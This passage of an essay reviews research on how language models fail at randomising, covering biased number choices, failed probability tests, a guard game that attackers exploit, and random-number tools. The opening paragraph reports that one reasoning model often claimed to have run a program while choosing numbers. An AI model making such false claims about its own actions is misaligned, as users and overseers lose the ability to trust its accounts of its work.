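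One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, reasons in writing before it answers. It considered dice, coin tosses, the current time and the digits of π, and often claimed to have run a program, but it chose much the same numbers as the others. People also favour 3 and 7, so Coronado-Blázquez concludes that the models reproduce human biases. This is only partly right, because people who are each asked once give a range of answers, while a single model gives nearly the same answer each time.

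Newer models have the same problem. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 probability distributions. When each number came from a separate request, ten of the eleven models failed on all 15. The test is strict enough that, with 1,000 answers, it would fail a model that answers "yes" 75% of the time instead of 70%, but many of the failures were much larger than that.

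Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked Google's Gemini models to act as a guard who inspects one of four servers, each with equal probability. An attacker who knows the guard's habits attacks the server that gets the fewest inspections. The attack would succeed 75% of the time against a truly random guard, 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash, and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

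Gu and colleagues suggest that much of the bias comes from the later stages of training, which turn a model that continues text into an assistant. When they asked two small assistant models for a random digit, each gave one digit a probability of over 65%. The versions without that training gave each digit a probability between 5% and 14%. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports a similar pattern in games that call for mixed strategies.

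Written reasoning can make a model worse at randomising, because the model may settle on an answer before the final draw. Foster told models the exact probability with which to choose each of two actions, for example one quarter and three quarters. Haiku and Gemini always gave the likelier action, and Luna gave the less likely one in only 6 of 960 replies, when about 166 would have been right. In many replies in the lopsided game, the model worked out the equilibrium mix correctly and then chose a single action, in one case writing "But since I have to pick one".

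When the models could see their earlier answers, they switched between actions too often, as people typically do, but to an extreme degree. Five of the six switched between the two actions 80% to 99% of the time when told to choose evenly. One of them, Gemma 4, chose each action exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences, whereas a fair coin would do this in about 12.

A random-number tool largely fixes this. With the tool, the three commercial models gave the less likely action 179, 178 and 168 times. But models must also decide to use it, and in the lopsided game Gemini did so in only 38% of decisions when the prize was largest. An opponent could still have profited from the habits of four of the six models. For the other two, Haiku and Luna, any such profit was too small to detect.

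How much this matters depends on the game. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) calculated the equilibria of 27 newly generated card games with betting. In situations where the equilibrium calls for mixing, they asked each model the same question ten times. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest average score in their tournament, varied its answer in only 9% of these situations. Yet if it played the rest of the game at equilibrium, an opponent who knew its habits could gain only about 0.02 chips a deal from them. The hidden cards probably explain much of this because, like Harsanyi's private bonuses, they keep an opponent from fully predicting a player who follows a fixed rule. The guard has no hidden cards, so an opponent who knows its habits can predict what it will do.

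An agent that uses a language model to simulate people can have the model state how likely each choice is, then use ordinary software to pick one with those probabilities. This avoids relying on the model's own draws. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) notes that a model told about a coin that lands heads 70% of the time can report this figure correctly even though its own draws don't match it. Only data from people can show whether the probabilities a model states match how people behave.

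### When a single prediction is enough

An agent can ignore the probabilities if they wouldn't change what it does. If the robot can't ask, and throwing away a wanted paper is as bad as keeping an unwanted one, it only needs to know whether the owner is more likely to want the paper or not. Even in the original example, it should throw the paper away whenever the chance that the owner wants it is below 1%, so it doesn't need to know whether the chance is 0.5% or 0.01%.

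A navigation app that suggests one route doesn't need a stochastic model to give directions either, although it benefits from one when learning road costs from imperfect driving. Ziebart and colleagues also took the road costs learned by the model that randomises at each junction and used them to find the lowest-cost route. This matched 77.7% of the drivers' routes on average, only about one percentage point less than the best model.

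Some choices are also so easy that people almost never vary, such as the choice between a guaranteed 98 tokens and a guaranteed 103. An agent would lose very little by assuming that everyone takes the 103.

Deterministic models work best against opponents that follow fixed rules, which today are often other programs. In the versions of the lopsided game with a larger prize for row players, Gemma 4 as row player chose top all 40 times for 65 of the 72 wordings that Foster tried. An opponent who knows the wording can therefore nearly always predict Gemma 4's choice.

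*Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) gives a guarantee for opponents that consistently follow one of a known list of rules, even if the predictor doesn't know the payoffs. Suppose each player has three actions, each of the nine combinations of actions can be a win, a loss or a draw, and there are ten possible rules. There are then 3⁹ × 10 = 196,830 combinations of payoffs and rule. The predictor names the action that most of the remaining combinations imply, and after each round discards those that were wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so the predictor can make at most 17 mistakes however long the game lasts. With a human opponent, the guarantee fails the first time the person departs from the rule, because that can permanently eliminate the right combination.
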